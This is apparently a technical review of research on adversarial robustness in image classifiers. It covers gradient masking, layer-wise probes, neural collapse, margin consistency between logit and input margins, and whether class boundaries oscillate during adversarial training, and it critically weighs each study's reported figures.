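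Under PGD, the clusters of these vectors stayed almost intact. But PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and here that gradient shrinks as it passes back through all the fitting steps. Shor and colleagues therefore tried several other attacks. One, which they named BOTTOM, computes gradients through a few fitting steps at a time. Another, BPDA, runs the fitting normally but replaces it with a simple pass-through when computing the gradient. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, for the smallest and largest perturbations.

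| Attack | MNIST, 4/256 | MNIST, 32/256 | Fashion-MNIST, 4/256 | Fashion-MNIST, 32/256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 97.6% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| PGD through all fitting steps | 94.9% | 80.3% | 79.1% | 48.0% |
| BOTTOM | 93.9% | 69.8% | 79.0% | 34.1% |
| AutoAttack | 96.8% | 44.0% | 80.8% | 5.0% |
| BPDA | 9.5% | 7.6% | 16.7% | 15.9% |

Shor and colleagues conclude that the classifier mostly hides its gradients, so ordinary PGD can't find the successful perturbations that exist. The intact clusters are therefore weak evidence of robustness, because they come from the PGD attack. Even at its largest size, that attack left 80.3% accuracy on MNIST, where random guessing would get 10%, so most of the images in such a plot would not have crossed a boundary.

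The BPDA figures look odd. They hardly change when the perturbation grows eightfold, and even the smallest perturbation reduces MNIST accuracy to chance. PGD needed a limit of 0.1, more than six times as large, to do the same to the undefended digit classifier of Rozenberg and colleagues. The BPDA test may contain an error, but the conclusion doesn't depend on BPDA alone, because AutoAttack, which includes a search without gradients, reduced Fashion-MNIST accuracy to 5.0% where PGD left 48.0%.

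### Inside the network

The embedding comes from the end of the encoder, but researchers can compute class means at any layer. Su and colleagues computed them from clean training images and assigned each attacked image to the class with the nearest mean. In the early layers of ordinary networks, this method classified about 40% of attacked images correctly in both the training and test sets. In the last layer, it classified none of the attacked training images correctly. The early layers also grouped attacked images by true class about as tightly as clean ones.

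Two sets of embeddings can have the same scatter and still differ systematically, so Su and colleagues go too far when they infer that clean and attacked images are indistinguishable in the early layers. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, found statistical differences in the outputs of early layers. They also retrained different parts of VGG and ResNet networks with clean or attacked images. Retraining only the later layers was not enough to make a network robust, so they trace the weakness to the early layers. The two accounts are compatible if the early layers introduce a small shift that the later layers amplify until the image changes class.

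Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, examined a much deeper network, a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-10. They added a linear classifier, known as a probe, to every layer. An attack on the network's final output hardly affected the probes except at the very last layers. When the attack made the network classify an image of a dog as a car, most of the probes still classified it as a dog.

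Attacks on the probes themselves reduced accuracy to zero at the targeted layer. Attacks on early, middle, or late layers mainly affected layers in the same part of the network. So the early layers resist attacks designed against the final output, but they aren't robust in general.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan hoped an attacker would struggle to fool all the layers at once. They combined the probes' predictions with a rule that limits the influence of any single layer, and gave the network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. Their best versions reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training.

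That robustness mostly disappeared when others designed attacks for this defence. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained models with the published code and first ran AutoAttack, which left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. The rule for combining layers was hiding the gradients, so they replaced it with a plain average, attacked this easier copy and applied the resulting images to the original. They also averaged the gradients over many draws of the random noise. Accuracy fell to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100, measured on 100 test images from each. These are corrected figures, because a first version of the evaluation mistakenly allowed perturbations above the limit.

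Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, obtained results close to Su and colleagues' 40%. They attacked a ResNet-20 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the angle between each layer's output and the class means. In the ResNet-20, three of the earlier layers each classified more than 35% of the attacked images correctly. A system that flags suspicious images and then lets these layers vote on them reached 44.2%, and 46.1% in the ResNet-18, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary outputs. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 92% to 83% and 80%. Sun and colleagues call this inherent robustness, but their attack targeted only the final output, and they picked the voting layers by their accuracy on attacked images. Given what happened with the layer-combining defence, 46% is better read as an upper limit, and the true accuracy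 may be much lower.

### Networks trained against attacks

Su and colleagues repeated their measurements on networks they had adversarially trained until the networks classified every training image correctly both before and after the attack. In these networks, attacked images still formed a simplex, which coincided with the one formed by clean images, although the attacked images scattered more widely around the class means. A classifier that picks the nearest class mean was therefore also robust on these images.

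The angle between the two sets of means grew early in training and then shrank to almost nothing. Su and colleagues suggest that the network initially has no clear clusters for an attack to break. As clean accuracy rises and clusters form, attacks have more effect, until further training brings the attacked images back to their own class. Networks they trained with smaller perturbations kept less of the simplex under the full attack at 8/255.

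TRADES also drove both parts of its loss towards zero, but it did not produce neural collapse. The measures of collapse, which approach zero as a network collapses, were roughly ten times as high as after adversarial training, and no simplex formed for clean or attacked images. Robustness therefore does not require neural collapse, and ordinary networks can collapse without being robust. *CÆNL* (2026), which describes a training method that controls collapse, accordingly treats robustness as something to test separately.

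The matching simplices also appeared only on training images. On test images, ordinary networks already fail to collapse fully, and the robust networks were even further from collapse. Robust accuracy was below 40% on test images, compared with 100% on training images, and the attacked test images formed no simplex. Both methods also overfitted, with robust accuracy on new images declining while the fit to the training images kept improving. So training for the 400 epochs that produce a neat simplex isn't necessarily good for robustness on new images.

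When Su and colleagues classified attacked images by the nearest class mean, adversarially trained networks did worse than ordinary ones in the early layers. But each network faced attacks made against itself, and an attack has to change more to fool a robust network, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### Newer architectures

Su and colleagues confirmed their main results on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, but they used the same two convolutional architectures. The evidence for transformers is fragmentary.

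Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, followed attacked images through the twelve layers of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer. They paired each of 500 ImageNet photographs with a randomly chosen target image and altered the photograph until its final embedding resembled the target's. The attacked photograph's representation stayed close to the original's in layers 0 to 2, drifted away in layers 3 to 8, and turned sharply towards the target's in layers 9 to 11.

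The attack optimises for the final resemblance, so that resemblance isn't a finding. The late turn is more informative, and it matches the probe results in the ResNet152. It also fits older work on convolutional networks. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) summarises that work as showing that, in an undefended network, the similarity between clean and attacked representations is typically high in early layers and close to zero at the end. Islam and colleagues nevertheless argue for intervening early. They damped the neurons that were important only for the attacked copies and report 77.8% accuracy on attacked images without retraining. As with the other defences that act inside the network, an attacker who accounts for the damping might succeed considerably more often.

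*Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) reports similar behavior in several medical vision transformers: images that differ imperceptibly can have very different embeddings, and very different images can have nearly the same one. Neither this study nor that of Islam and colleagues started with embeddings that had been measured to form a simplex, so they show large movements but not moves from one corner of a simplex to another.

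Transformers can form the simplex, or something close to it. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a small vision transformer trained on MNIST reached 98.8% test accuracy. Its ratio of within-class to between-class scatter levelled off at 0.015 to 0.021, below the relaxed threshold for collapse (0.05) but above the strict one (0.01). *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) reports tight classes and simplex-like classifier vectors for the small transformer ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. No published experiment seems to have repeated Su and colleagues' full procedure, including the noise control and the circular attack, on such a collapsed transformer.

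## Whether separation predicts robustness across models

A network with larger margins can be less robust than another, even when larger margins predict robustness among the images within a network. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The ordinary networks had much larger logit margins, but strong gradient attacks reduced their accuracy from 94.5% to zero. The adversarially trained networks had many logit margins near zero and few above 5, yet they kept 41.5% accuracy under attack. Within the adversarially trained networks, images with larger logit margins were much more likely to withstand the attack.

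A difference in steepness between the two kinds of network could explain this. Within one adversarially trained network, steepness may vary less from image to image, so the order of the margins matters more.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins and input margins put images in the same order. For any two images x₁ and x₂,

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂)

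where d_in is the input margin and d_out the logit margin. The property is useful because a logit margin takes a single run of the network, while estimating an input margin takes an attack.

They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every attack size ε, some threshold on the logit margin perfectly separates the images whose predicted class an attack of that size can change from those whose class it can't. If the logit margin and the input margin rank images differently, some image A has a smaller logit margin but a larger input margin than some image B. When ε equals B's input margin, B is vulnerable and A is safe, but any threshold that flags B also flags A, because A's logit margin is smaller. If the two rankings agree, the largest logit margin among the vulnerable images works as the threshold.

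Real networks satisfy this only approximately, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, τ. It is 1 if both margins put every pair of images in the same order, 0 if they do so for half the pairs, and −1 if they do so for none. A value of 0.75 means that they agree on about 88% of pairs.

They tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, most of them from the public collection RobustBench. To estimate input margins, they ran FAB on all 10,000 test images. FAB is the attack in AutoAttack that searches for the smallest successful change, and they set no limit on the size of that change. FAB can miss a closer boundary point, so they checked its results against AutoAttack. The share of correctly classified images with an estimated margin above 8/255 differed from AutoAttack's robust accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage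 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

For 30 of the networks, the correlation was between 0.68 and about 0.86. The table shows six of the CIFAR-10 networks. To calculate the false alarm rate, Ngnawé and colleagues set the logit-margin threshold to catch 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255, then measured the share of safe images it also flagged.

| Network | τ | False alarms | Robust accuracy |
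|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training with PGD | 0.75 | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 0.74 | 30.9% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-18, MART (a variant that emphasises misclassified images) | 0.68 | 29.8% | 39.1% |
| XCiT-S12, a vision transformer | 0.75 | 24.7% | 56.1% |
| WideResNet, Ding and colleagues' margin training | 0.28 | 82.6% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet, Xu and colleagues' margin training | 0.43 | 83.4% | 63.9% |

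Both exceptions come from training methods designed to enlarge input margins. Perhaps such training enlarges input margins without ordering the logit margins in the same way, but this can't fully explain the exceptions. A network that Ding and colleagues trained against ℓ2 attacks had a correlation of 0.66, the lowest of ten such networks but far above 0.28. Xu and colleagues' network was among the most robust of the 32, so a network can resist attacks well even if its logit margins poorly predict which images are vulnerable.

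The embeddings of both exceptions still contained information about the input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues measured input margins for 5,000 training images and trained a small network to predict them from the embeddings. Ranking test images by the predicted margins instead of the logit margins raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for Ding and colleagues' network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for Xu and colleagues'. Ranking them by the exact feature margins raised τ only to 0.32 and 0.45.

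### Why a Lipschitz limit is not enough

A small Lipschitz constant does not make a network margin-consistent. Suppose the logit margin can fall by at most 10 per unit of change in the image. Image A, with an input margin of 0.1, then has a logit margin of at most 1, and image B, with an input margin of 0.2, has one of at most 2. Within these limits, A's logit margin could be 0.9 and B's 0.3, so A would have the larger logit margin despite its smaller input margin.

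*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives a similar one-sided bound for logits. If a perturbation flips the predicted class, the clean logit margin was at most √2 times the distance the logits moved. An image with a small logit margin can still keep its predicted class if the perturbation barely moves its logits.

The order is preserved only if the encoder's steepness is similar around different images. If the encoder stretched the distance to the boundary by the same factor for every image, the feature margin would be that factor times the input margin. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that something close to this happens in margin-consistent networks. In their measurements, images with larger input margins also had embeddings farther from those of their nearest adversarial examples, and these distances correlated with the logit margins. These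 results fit the explanation but do not show that the stretching is uniform.

Complete neural collapse would put every image of a class exactly on its class mean. Those images would all have the same logit margin, so logit margins couldn't rank them by input margin. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that real networks don't collapse completely, and that an image's remaining distance from its class mean carries the information about its input margin.

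### Limits of the logit margin as a warning

A logit margin means little unless we know which network produced it. In the ResNet-18 trained with PGD, a logit-margin threshold of 11.04 caught 95% of the vulnerable images. In a more robust ResNet-18, with 51.1% robust accuracy, the corresponding threshold was 1.20. A margin of 5 would therefore suggest that an image is vulnerable in the first network but robust in the second.

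Ngnawé and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating each network separately. They attack 500 random test images, choose the threshold that best reproduces the robust accuracy on that subset, and apply it to the whole test set. For the margin-consistent networks, this estimates robust accuracy well with a fraction of the usual computation. The method still requires an attack, and the threshold can't be reused for a new network.

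The method applies to clean images, not ones already attacked. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the thresholds also flagged adversarial examples from FAB, because their logit margins were very small. But FAB searches for points just across the boundary, while the targeted attacks of Su and colleagues moved embeddings much deeper into the wrong region, where logit margins can be large.

Later work has applied the idea more often than it has tested it. Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, used logit margins to identify uncertain microscope slides of lung cancer and give them more weight in training. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, but describe these as alignment between features and logits. With a linear classifier, feature margins and logit margins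 are closely tied by definition, so a high correlation between them is expected and is little evidence of robustness to attacks. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes using logit margins to choose which training images to attack. Ngnawé and colleagues studied networks that were already robust, so their results don't establish that ranking by logit margin is reliable early in training.

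### Wide margins on training images

A much larger comparison shows that training margins can be misleading. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,344 networks trained on CIFAR-10, varying eight choices such as the architecture, the training method and the use of extra data. It measured each network's robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. Some networks resisted the attack on every training image, but none exceeded 65% robust accuracy on test images.

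Networks with wider margins on attacked training images tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Here the margin is the difference between class probabilities rather than logits. Kim and colleagues conclude that enlarging margins beyond a certain point harms robustness on new images.

The correlation alone does not prove this, because most of it seems to reflect how closely a network fits its training images. A network that fits the attacked training images closely has wide margins and high robust accuracy on them, and the gap is calculated from that same accuracy. An ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy on either training or test images, so its gap is close to zero. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with similar losses on attacked training images, the average correlation fell to 0.13, which suggests that wide margins add little information beyond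 how closely the network fits those images.

No other measure was reliable under every training setup either. Boundary thickness, an extension of the margin, tracked the gap well among networks trained with ordinary adversarial training, but not when Kim and colleagues pooled all the training methods. Local steepness predicted robust accuracy better than it predicted the gap. All these results use a ten-step PGD attack, which may overestimate the robustness of some networks.

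### Forty-eight small networks

Ismalej and colleagues measured how far attacks move the embeddings, rather than margins. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained three without a defense and 45 against one of three single-step attacks at one of five perturbation budgets (ε), with three runs for each combination. The attacks were FGSM, an ℓ2 attack that scales the gradient to a fixed Euclidean length, and an ℓ∞ attack that scales it so that the most sensitive pixel moves by ε.

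They measured displacement, the average distance between an image's clean and attacked embeddings divided by the typical distance between two clean embeddings. They also measured neighbour recovery, the share of attacked images whose own clean embedding was among the ten clean embeddings nearest to the attacked one. A stable network should have low displacement and a recovery close to 1.

Ismalej and colleagues tested each defended network against the attack it was trained on, and the networks trained on the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy. But across the three attacks at the largest budget, these networks had the largest average displacement (0.233) and the lowest recovery (0.30) of the defended networks. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and geometry can rank the same defences in opposite orders.

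However, the attacks differed in strength, even though FGSM and the ℓ∞ attack had the same nominal ε. At the largest budget, the average FGSM perturbation had a Euclidean length of 2.63, and the average ℓ∞ perturbation only 0.64. The table shows each network's accuracy under all three attacks at that budget.

| Trained on | FGSM attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 3.8% | 9.2% | 51.4% |
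| FGSM | 53.3% | 38.9% | 75.6% |
| ℓ2 attack | 48.5% | 49.9% | 75.8% |
| ℓ∞ attack | 19.2% | 24.8% | 74.1% |

When every network faced the same attack, the ℓ∞-trained networks were the least accurate of the defended networks, even against the attack they had trained on. They look best only if we compare their 74.1% accuracy with the 53.3% and 49.9% that the other defended networks reached against their own, stronger attacks. Under the same attack, average displacement also ranks them last among the defended networks, so most of the apparent conflict between the two measures disappears.

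The geometric ranking depends on how Ismalej and colleagues measured it. They took the main measurements after projecting the 64-dimensional embeddings into three dimensions, and this projection changes which points are neighbours. For the undefended networks under FGSM at 16/255, recovery was 0.87 in the original space and 0.25 in the projection. They also measured the difference between the clean and attacked embeddings as two sets of points. Under the ℓ2 attack at the largest budget, the ℓ∞-trained networks had the smallest difference of all the networks in the original space, but in the projection their difference was nearly twice that of the other defended networks.

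In all 45 comparisons, displacement was no larger in the defended networks than in the undefended ones. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) reports a consistent result for larger networks, comparing ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 by how sensitive their embeddings were to small image changes. This measure separated ordinary networks from those trained with PGD, TRADES and MART (scores of 0.99, 1.22 and 1.14, respectively). It distinguished PGD from TRADES much less clearly (0.28) and hardly distinguished PGD from MART. Embedding sensitivity may therefore be more useful for telling whether a network is defended than for choosing between defences.

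### Features that classes share

Robustness seems to depend on more than class separation, which might be greatest if classes had no features in common. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) found that the most robust networks share features between classes. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both automobile and truck.

To measure this, Wei and colleagues multiplied each embedding coordinate by its weight in the logit of the image's true class, which gives the coordinate's contribution to that logit. They averaged these contributions over the attacked test images of each class, computed the cosine between the average vectors of every two classes, and added up the positive cosines. A high total means that the classifier relies on many of the same coordinates for different classes.

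In a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, this score rose from 16.7 after 10 passes through the data to 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint, after 108 passes, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training, at 200 passes. Robust accuracy on test images rose from 36.9% to 47.8% and then fell to 42.5%, a decline known as robust overfitting. The drop in shared features between the best and last checkpoints also appeared on CIFAR-100, on a larger set of small photographs, under ℓ2 training and in a small vision transformer.

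The score alone does not predict robustness. The network had a lower score at the end of training than after 10 passes, but its robust accuracy was higher. Wei and colleagues also report low scores for ordinary networks, but they calculated those from clean images, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores for adversarially trained networks.

They explain the pattern with a simplified model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. A feature that is present varies around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, and an absent one is zero. The classifier gives weight w₁ to a class's own feature and w₂ to each shared feature, and an attacker can change every feature by up to ε. A feature that the correct class shares with one rival doesn't help against that rival, but it does help against the other. The worst-case logit margin is therefore

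w₁E + w₂ · min(C₁, C₂) − 2ε(w₁ + w₂)

where E is the value of the sample's own feature and C₁ and C₂ are the values of its two shared ones. On average, the smaller of C₁ and C₂ is μ − σ/√π, so raising w₂ increases the average margin only if ε is below (μ − σ/√π)/2. Raising w₁ helps up to μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, these limits are 0.36 and 0.5, and for any ε between them, training keeps each class's own feature and drops the shared ones.

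Wei and colleagues prove that using the shared features nevertheless makes the correct class more likely to beat any given rival under attack. With equal weights, the expected advantage over that rival doubles, while the noise grows only by a factor of √2. But a correct prediction has to beat both rivals. For ε = 0.4 in the same example, the correct class beats both about 66% of the time using its own feature alone and about 57% with equal weights. The model shows why strong attacks can make training discard shared features, but not that discarding them always lowers robust accuracy.

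Experiments on distillation, in which one network learns to copy another's outputs, give more direct evidence that relations between classes matter. Wei and colleagues found that adversarial training with distillation kept the sharing score nearly constant between the best and last checkpoints and reduced robust overfitting. Earlier, Seguin and colleagues trained new networks on clean images to copy the logits of an adversarially trained one. Some of the robustness carried over, but altering the logits of the less likely classes weakened it. One alteration shuffled these logits among the classes, which kept their values but destroyed the information about which classes resemble each other.

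Classes can share features and still be well separated, because a classifier can use wheels to rule out horses and other features to tell automobiles from trucks. A simplex puts automobiles as far from trucks as from horses. Su and colleagues' TRADES networks became robust without forming a simplex, so robustness doesn't require equal distances between classes. A training method that pushes every pair of classes equally far apart could therefore remove similarities that help against attacks.

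## Whether class regions oscillate during adversarial training

Xie and colleagues claimed in 2019 that perturbed training images make classes "oscillate" around their initial positions and collide. They studied biometric recognition, where each class is one person and the system matches two images if their embeddings lie within a threshold distance. In their account, training on perturbed images helps because the optimiser has to stop the oscillation and move the classes farther apart.

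### How DVSP works

Their method, deep variational sphere projection (DVSP), starts from the information bottleneck, which trains an encoder to maximise

I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X)

Here X is the image, Y the person's identity and Z the embedding. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The embedding should reveal who the person is but little else about the image, so that small changes to the image have little effect. The number β sets the balance between these aims.

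These terms are intractable to compute exactly, so Xie and colleagues use a known approximation. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance for every coordinate, which define a distribution of possible embeddings. A classifier is trained to identify the person from random samples of this distribution. A penalty, weighted by β, pulls every distribution towards a standard one centred on the origin. This limits what the embedding can reveal about the image, but it also draws the means for images of different people closer together.

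DVSP avoids this crowding by rescaling each mean to a fixed length, so that it lies on a sphere. The penalty can still shorten μ(x), but that doesn't change the angle between two people's means. DVSP then places a small sphere around each rescaled mean, with a radius equal to the average of the image's variances. The classifier has to identify the person from random points on this small sphere. If the small spheres of two people overlap, the classifier makes mistakes, and the optimiser can reduce them by increasing the angle between the spheres' centres.

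Finally, Xie and colleagues add a perturbed copy of each training image:

x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓL / ||∇ₓL||

where L is the training objective and ε is 0.1. The encoder maps this copy to a slightly different place, so its small sphere moves too. Xie and colleagues argue that the small spheres of different people then collide easily, because their centres can only move along the surface of the large sphere.

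### What the DVSP results support

To measure robustness, Xie and colleagues searched for the smallest Euclidean change to one person's image that would make it match an image of someone else. They averaged the sizes of these changes over pairs of images and pairs of people, and called the result the robustness index. They also report the equal error rate, which is the share of false matches at the threshold where it equals the share of missed matches.

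They tested the methods on MNIST, treating each digit as a person, and on photographs of faces. For the faces, they trained on 494,414 images of 10,575 people and tested on 5,749 other people. They compared the methods with the plain information bottleneck, center loss (which pulls each class towards its centre) and SphereFace (which also puts embeddings on a sphere).

| Method | MNIST error rate | MNIST robustness index | Faces error rate | Faces robustness index |
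|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | 1.267% | 1.111 | 2.133% | 1.393 |
| Center loss | 1.562% | 1.245 | 2.000% | 0.612 |
| SphereFace | 2.146% | 1.299 | 1.933% | 0.572 |
| DVSP | 0.725% | 2.292 | 1.593% | 4.602 |

DVSP did best on every measure, but these results are weak evidence about oscillation because Xie and colleagues did not track where the classes were during training. DVSP also differs from the plain information bottleneck in both the sphere projection and the perturbed images, and they report no version with only one of them. They do not describe any of the comparison methods as adversarially trained. Training on perturbed images often makes attacks harder, so it could explain part of DVSP's advantage whether or not any class oscillated. They also chose β and the radius of the large sphere to balance the error rate against the robustness index, so they partly tuned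 DVSP for that index, on which it did so well.

The formula for x′ also has a problem. Training maximises L, and the printed formula changes the image in the direction that increases L. The resulting copy would be easier to identify than the original, so it would not push different people's spheres into each other. This may be a misprint, since the paper's formula for the penalty also has a wrong sign, in front of the log-variance term.

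Even with the sign corrected, perturbed images could widen the gaps between classes without any oscillation. Suppose two people's centres lie on a circle of radius 1, and each has a circle of radius 0.3 around it. The smaller circles touch when the centres are 35 degrees apart. If a perturbation can turn each centre 10 degrees towards the other, the clean centres must be at least 55 degrees apart to keep all the smaller circles from overlapping. Training on clean and perturbed images together therefore favours a wider gap from the start.

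### Distance to the boundary over training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues measured the movement of decision boundaries more directly. After every epoch, they used an attack called DeepFool to estimate the average distance from 1,000 random images to the boundary. DeepFool approximates the network near an image by a linear classifier, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that classifier, and repeats until the network's prediction changes. The length of the total change to the image is the estimated distance.

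In ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, the average distance jumped during the first epoch and then declined over the rest of the 40 epochs. The decline began while the test error was still improving, so overfitting can't fully explain it. For adversarial training, Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of the images in each batch with images perturbed by PGD. The average distance then stayed much higher and declined only slightly. On MNIST it rose a little, and the average Euclidean distance was nearly twice as large as in ordinary training.

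Moving the boundary closer to an image can be helpful, because training has to move it towards a misclassified image and then past it to correct the error. In both kinds of training, the average distance from misclassified images to the boundary fell. An image that the boundary has only just passed is correctly classified but has a tiny margin, so it lowers the average margin of the correctly classified images.

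The averages show a trend over epochs, but they could hide a lot of change in the margins of individual images. If half of the images gained 0.1 in margin and the other half lost 0.1, the average would not change. An epoch also contains many updates, so a boundary could move back and forth between two measurements.

### The speed of the boundary

Xu and colleagues derived a formula for how fast the boundary moves away from a single image during an update. Let x̂ be the boundary point nearest to the image, and let φ be the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so that φ is zero at x̂. The speed is

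s = (∇_θ φ(x̂, θ) · θ′) / ||∇ₓ φ(x̂, θ)||

where θ′ is the rate at which training changes the weights θ. The numerator is how fast the update raises φ at x̂. If it is positive, the network begins to classify x̂ correctly, so the boundary must have moved beyond x̂, away from the image. The denominator is the slope of φ at x̂. The steeper the slope, the shorter the distance to the new point where φ is zero. If an update raises φ by 0.02 and the slope is 5, the boundary moves away by about 0.004.

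In a linear classifier in the plane, one update can help one image and harm another. Let the weight vector be w = (1, 0), so the boundary is the vertical axis, and let two images of the same class lie at (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with a margin of 1. If training turns w anticlockwise by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the boundary turns with it, and the margins become 1.09 and 0.90. Turning w the other way would swap these numbers. The formula gives initial speeds of +1 and −1 per radian.

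To see how often this happens in real networks, Xu and colleagues applied a single adversarial training update to two partly trained ResNet-18 networks. One had been trained normally and had 85% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The other had been trained adversarially and had 75% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy. They replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation so that the boundary would be the same in training and testing. For each correctly classified image in the batch, they searched for the nearest boundary point and kept only points that passed a check on the quality of the search.

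Among images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though these images were in the batch that Xu and colleagues used to compute the update. The formula gives the boundary's speed at one instant, for the nearest boundary point that the search found. A full update changes the weights by a finite amount, so a different part of the boundary could become the nearest.

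In an oscillation, the same image would repeatedly gain and lose margin. A negative speed alone does not show this. In the two-point example, a single turn brings the boundary closer to one of the images, and the boundary never has to turn back.

Xu and colleagues also tracked the share of vulnerable images that were losing margin as training progressed, leaving out the first ten epochs because the network classified too few images correctly. The share decreased over time but never reached zero. This doesn't settle whether the boundary oscillates, because if the share stays at 29%, the same images could be losing margin at every step, or different images at different steps. Xu and colleagues also smoothed the curve, which makes rapid changes harder to see.

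### Training that favours the smallest margins

Xu and colleagues designed a training method, DyART (dynamics-aware robust training), to reduce these conflicts. It adds a cost to the ordinary loss for every correctly classified image whose margin R is below a threshold r₀:

h(R) = exp(−αR) / α

The slope of this loss is −exp(−αR), so enlarging the smallest margins reduces it most. A larger α strengthens this effect. Finding the nearest point on the exact boundary would be too slow, so DyART uses a smoothed boundary that lies slightly closer to the image. One DyART update on a ResNet-18 still took 1.17 seconds, compared with 0.53 seconds for PGD adversarial training.

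On the naturally trained network, 29.2% of the most vulnerable images (those with margins below 4/255) were losing margin under an adversarial training update, compared with 15.3% under a DyART update on the same batch.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for full training runs, with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. In the last row, α is zero, so all margins below the threshold have equal weight. The two DyART rows otherwise use the same settings.

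| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 85.7% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 48.1% | 16.5% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 54.3% | 21.6% | 46.7% | 16.8% |
| DyART | 85.6% | 54.7% | 20.8% | 49.7% | 18.0% |
| DyART, equal weights | 85.1% | 54.8% | 21.6% | 46.2% | 18.1% |

DyART was about 1.5 points more robust than adversarial training with PGD at 8/255 on both data sets. Its main advantage over TRADES on CIFAR-10 was clean accuracy. The version with equal weights was just as robust at 8/255, so favouring the smallest margins doesn't explain the gain in robustness, but it did improve clean accuracy, especially on Tiny-ImageNet.

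The preference was also weak in the CIFAR-10 run. With α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, an image at the boundary has a weight of 1, and an image just below the threshold has a weight of 0.83. Most of the improvement in robustness may therefore come from enlarging input margins directly. Adding ten million generated training images had a much larger effect, raising DyART's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 54.7% to 63.9%.

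### Whether old boundaries return

If a boundary moved in a cycle, attacks made against an early version of the network might become effective again later. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) reports a relevant test. The researchers adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, then attacked it with images made against its own weights from earlier epochs. The attacks used ten PGD steps and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

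The finished network classified attacks from the initial epochs almost as accurately as clean images. Attacks from later epochs were more effective, and the network's accuracy dropped on attacks from the epochs when the learning rate was reduced.

This pattern suggests that the network moved away from its early boundaries and did not return. Attacks from one network often work on a similar one, so the final network's boundary was probably more similar to the later boundaries. But the test compares whole epochs with a single final network, so it can't rule out small oscillations from one update to the next. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of where a boundary lies, because two different boundaries could resist the same attacks.

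### A game in which training never settles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that a form of adversarial training can keep moving a boundary back and forth forever. They studied a linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, which predicts the sign of w·x. They treat training as a game between an attacker, who can change every feature of x by up to ε, and a trainer, who chooses w. The trainer minimises the average of

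max(0, 1 − y w·(x + δ)) + (λ/2)||w||²

where δ is the attacker's change. The first part penalises points that are misclassified or too close to the boundary, and the second penalises large weights.

In each round, the attacker finds the worst change to the data for the current w, and the trainer then finds the best w for the attacked data, which stay fixed. The attacker's best move is to lower each feature with a positive weight by ε in the positive class and raise it by ε in the negative class, and to do the reverse for features with a negative weight.

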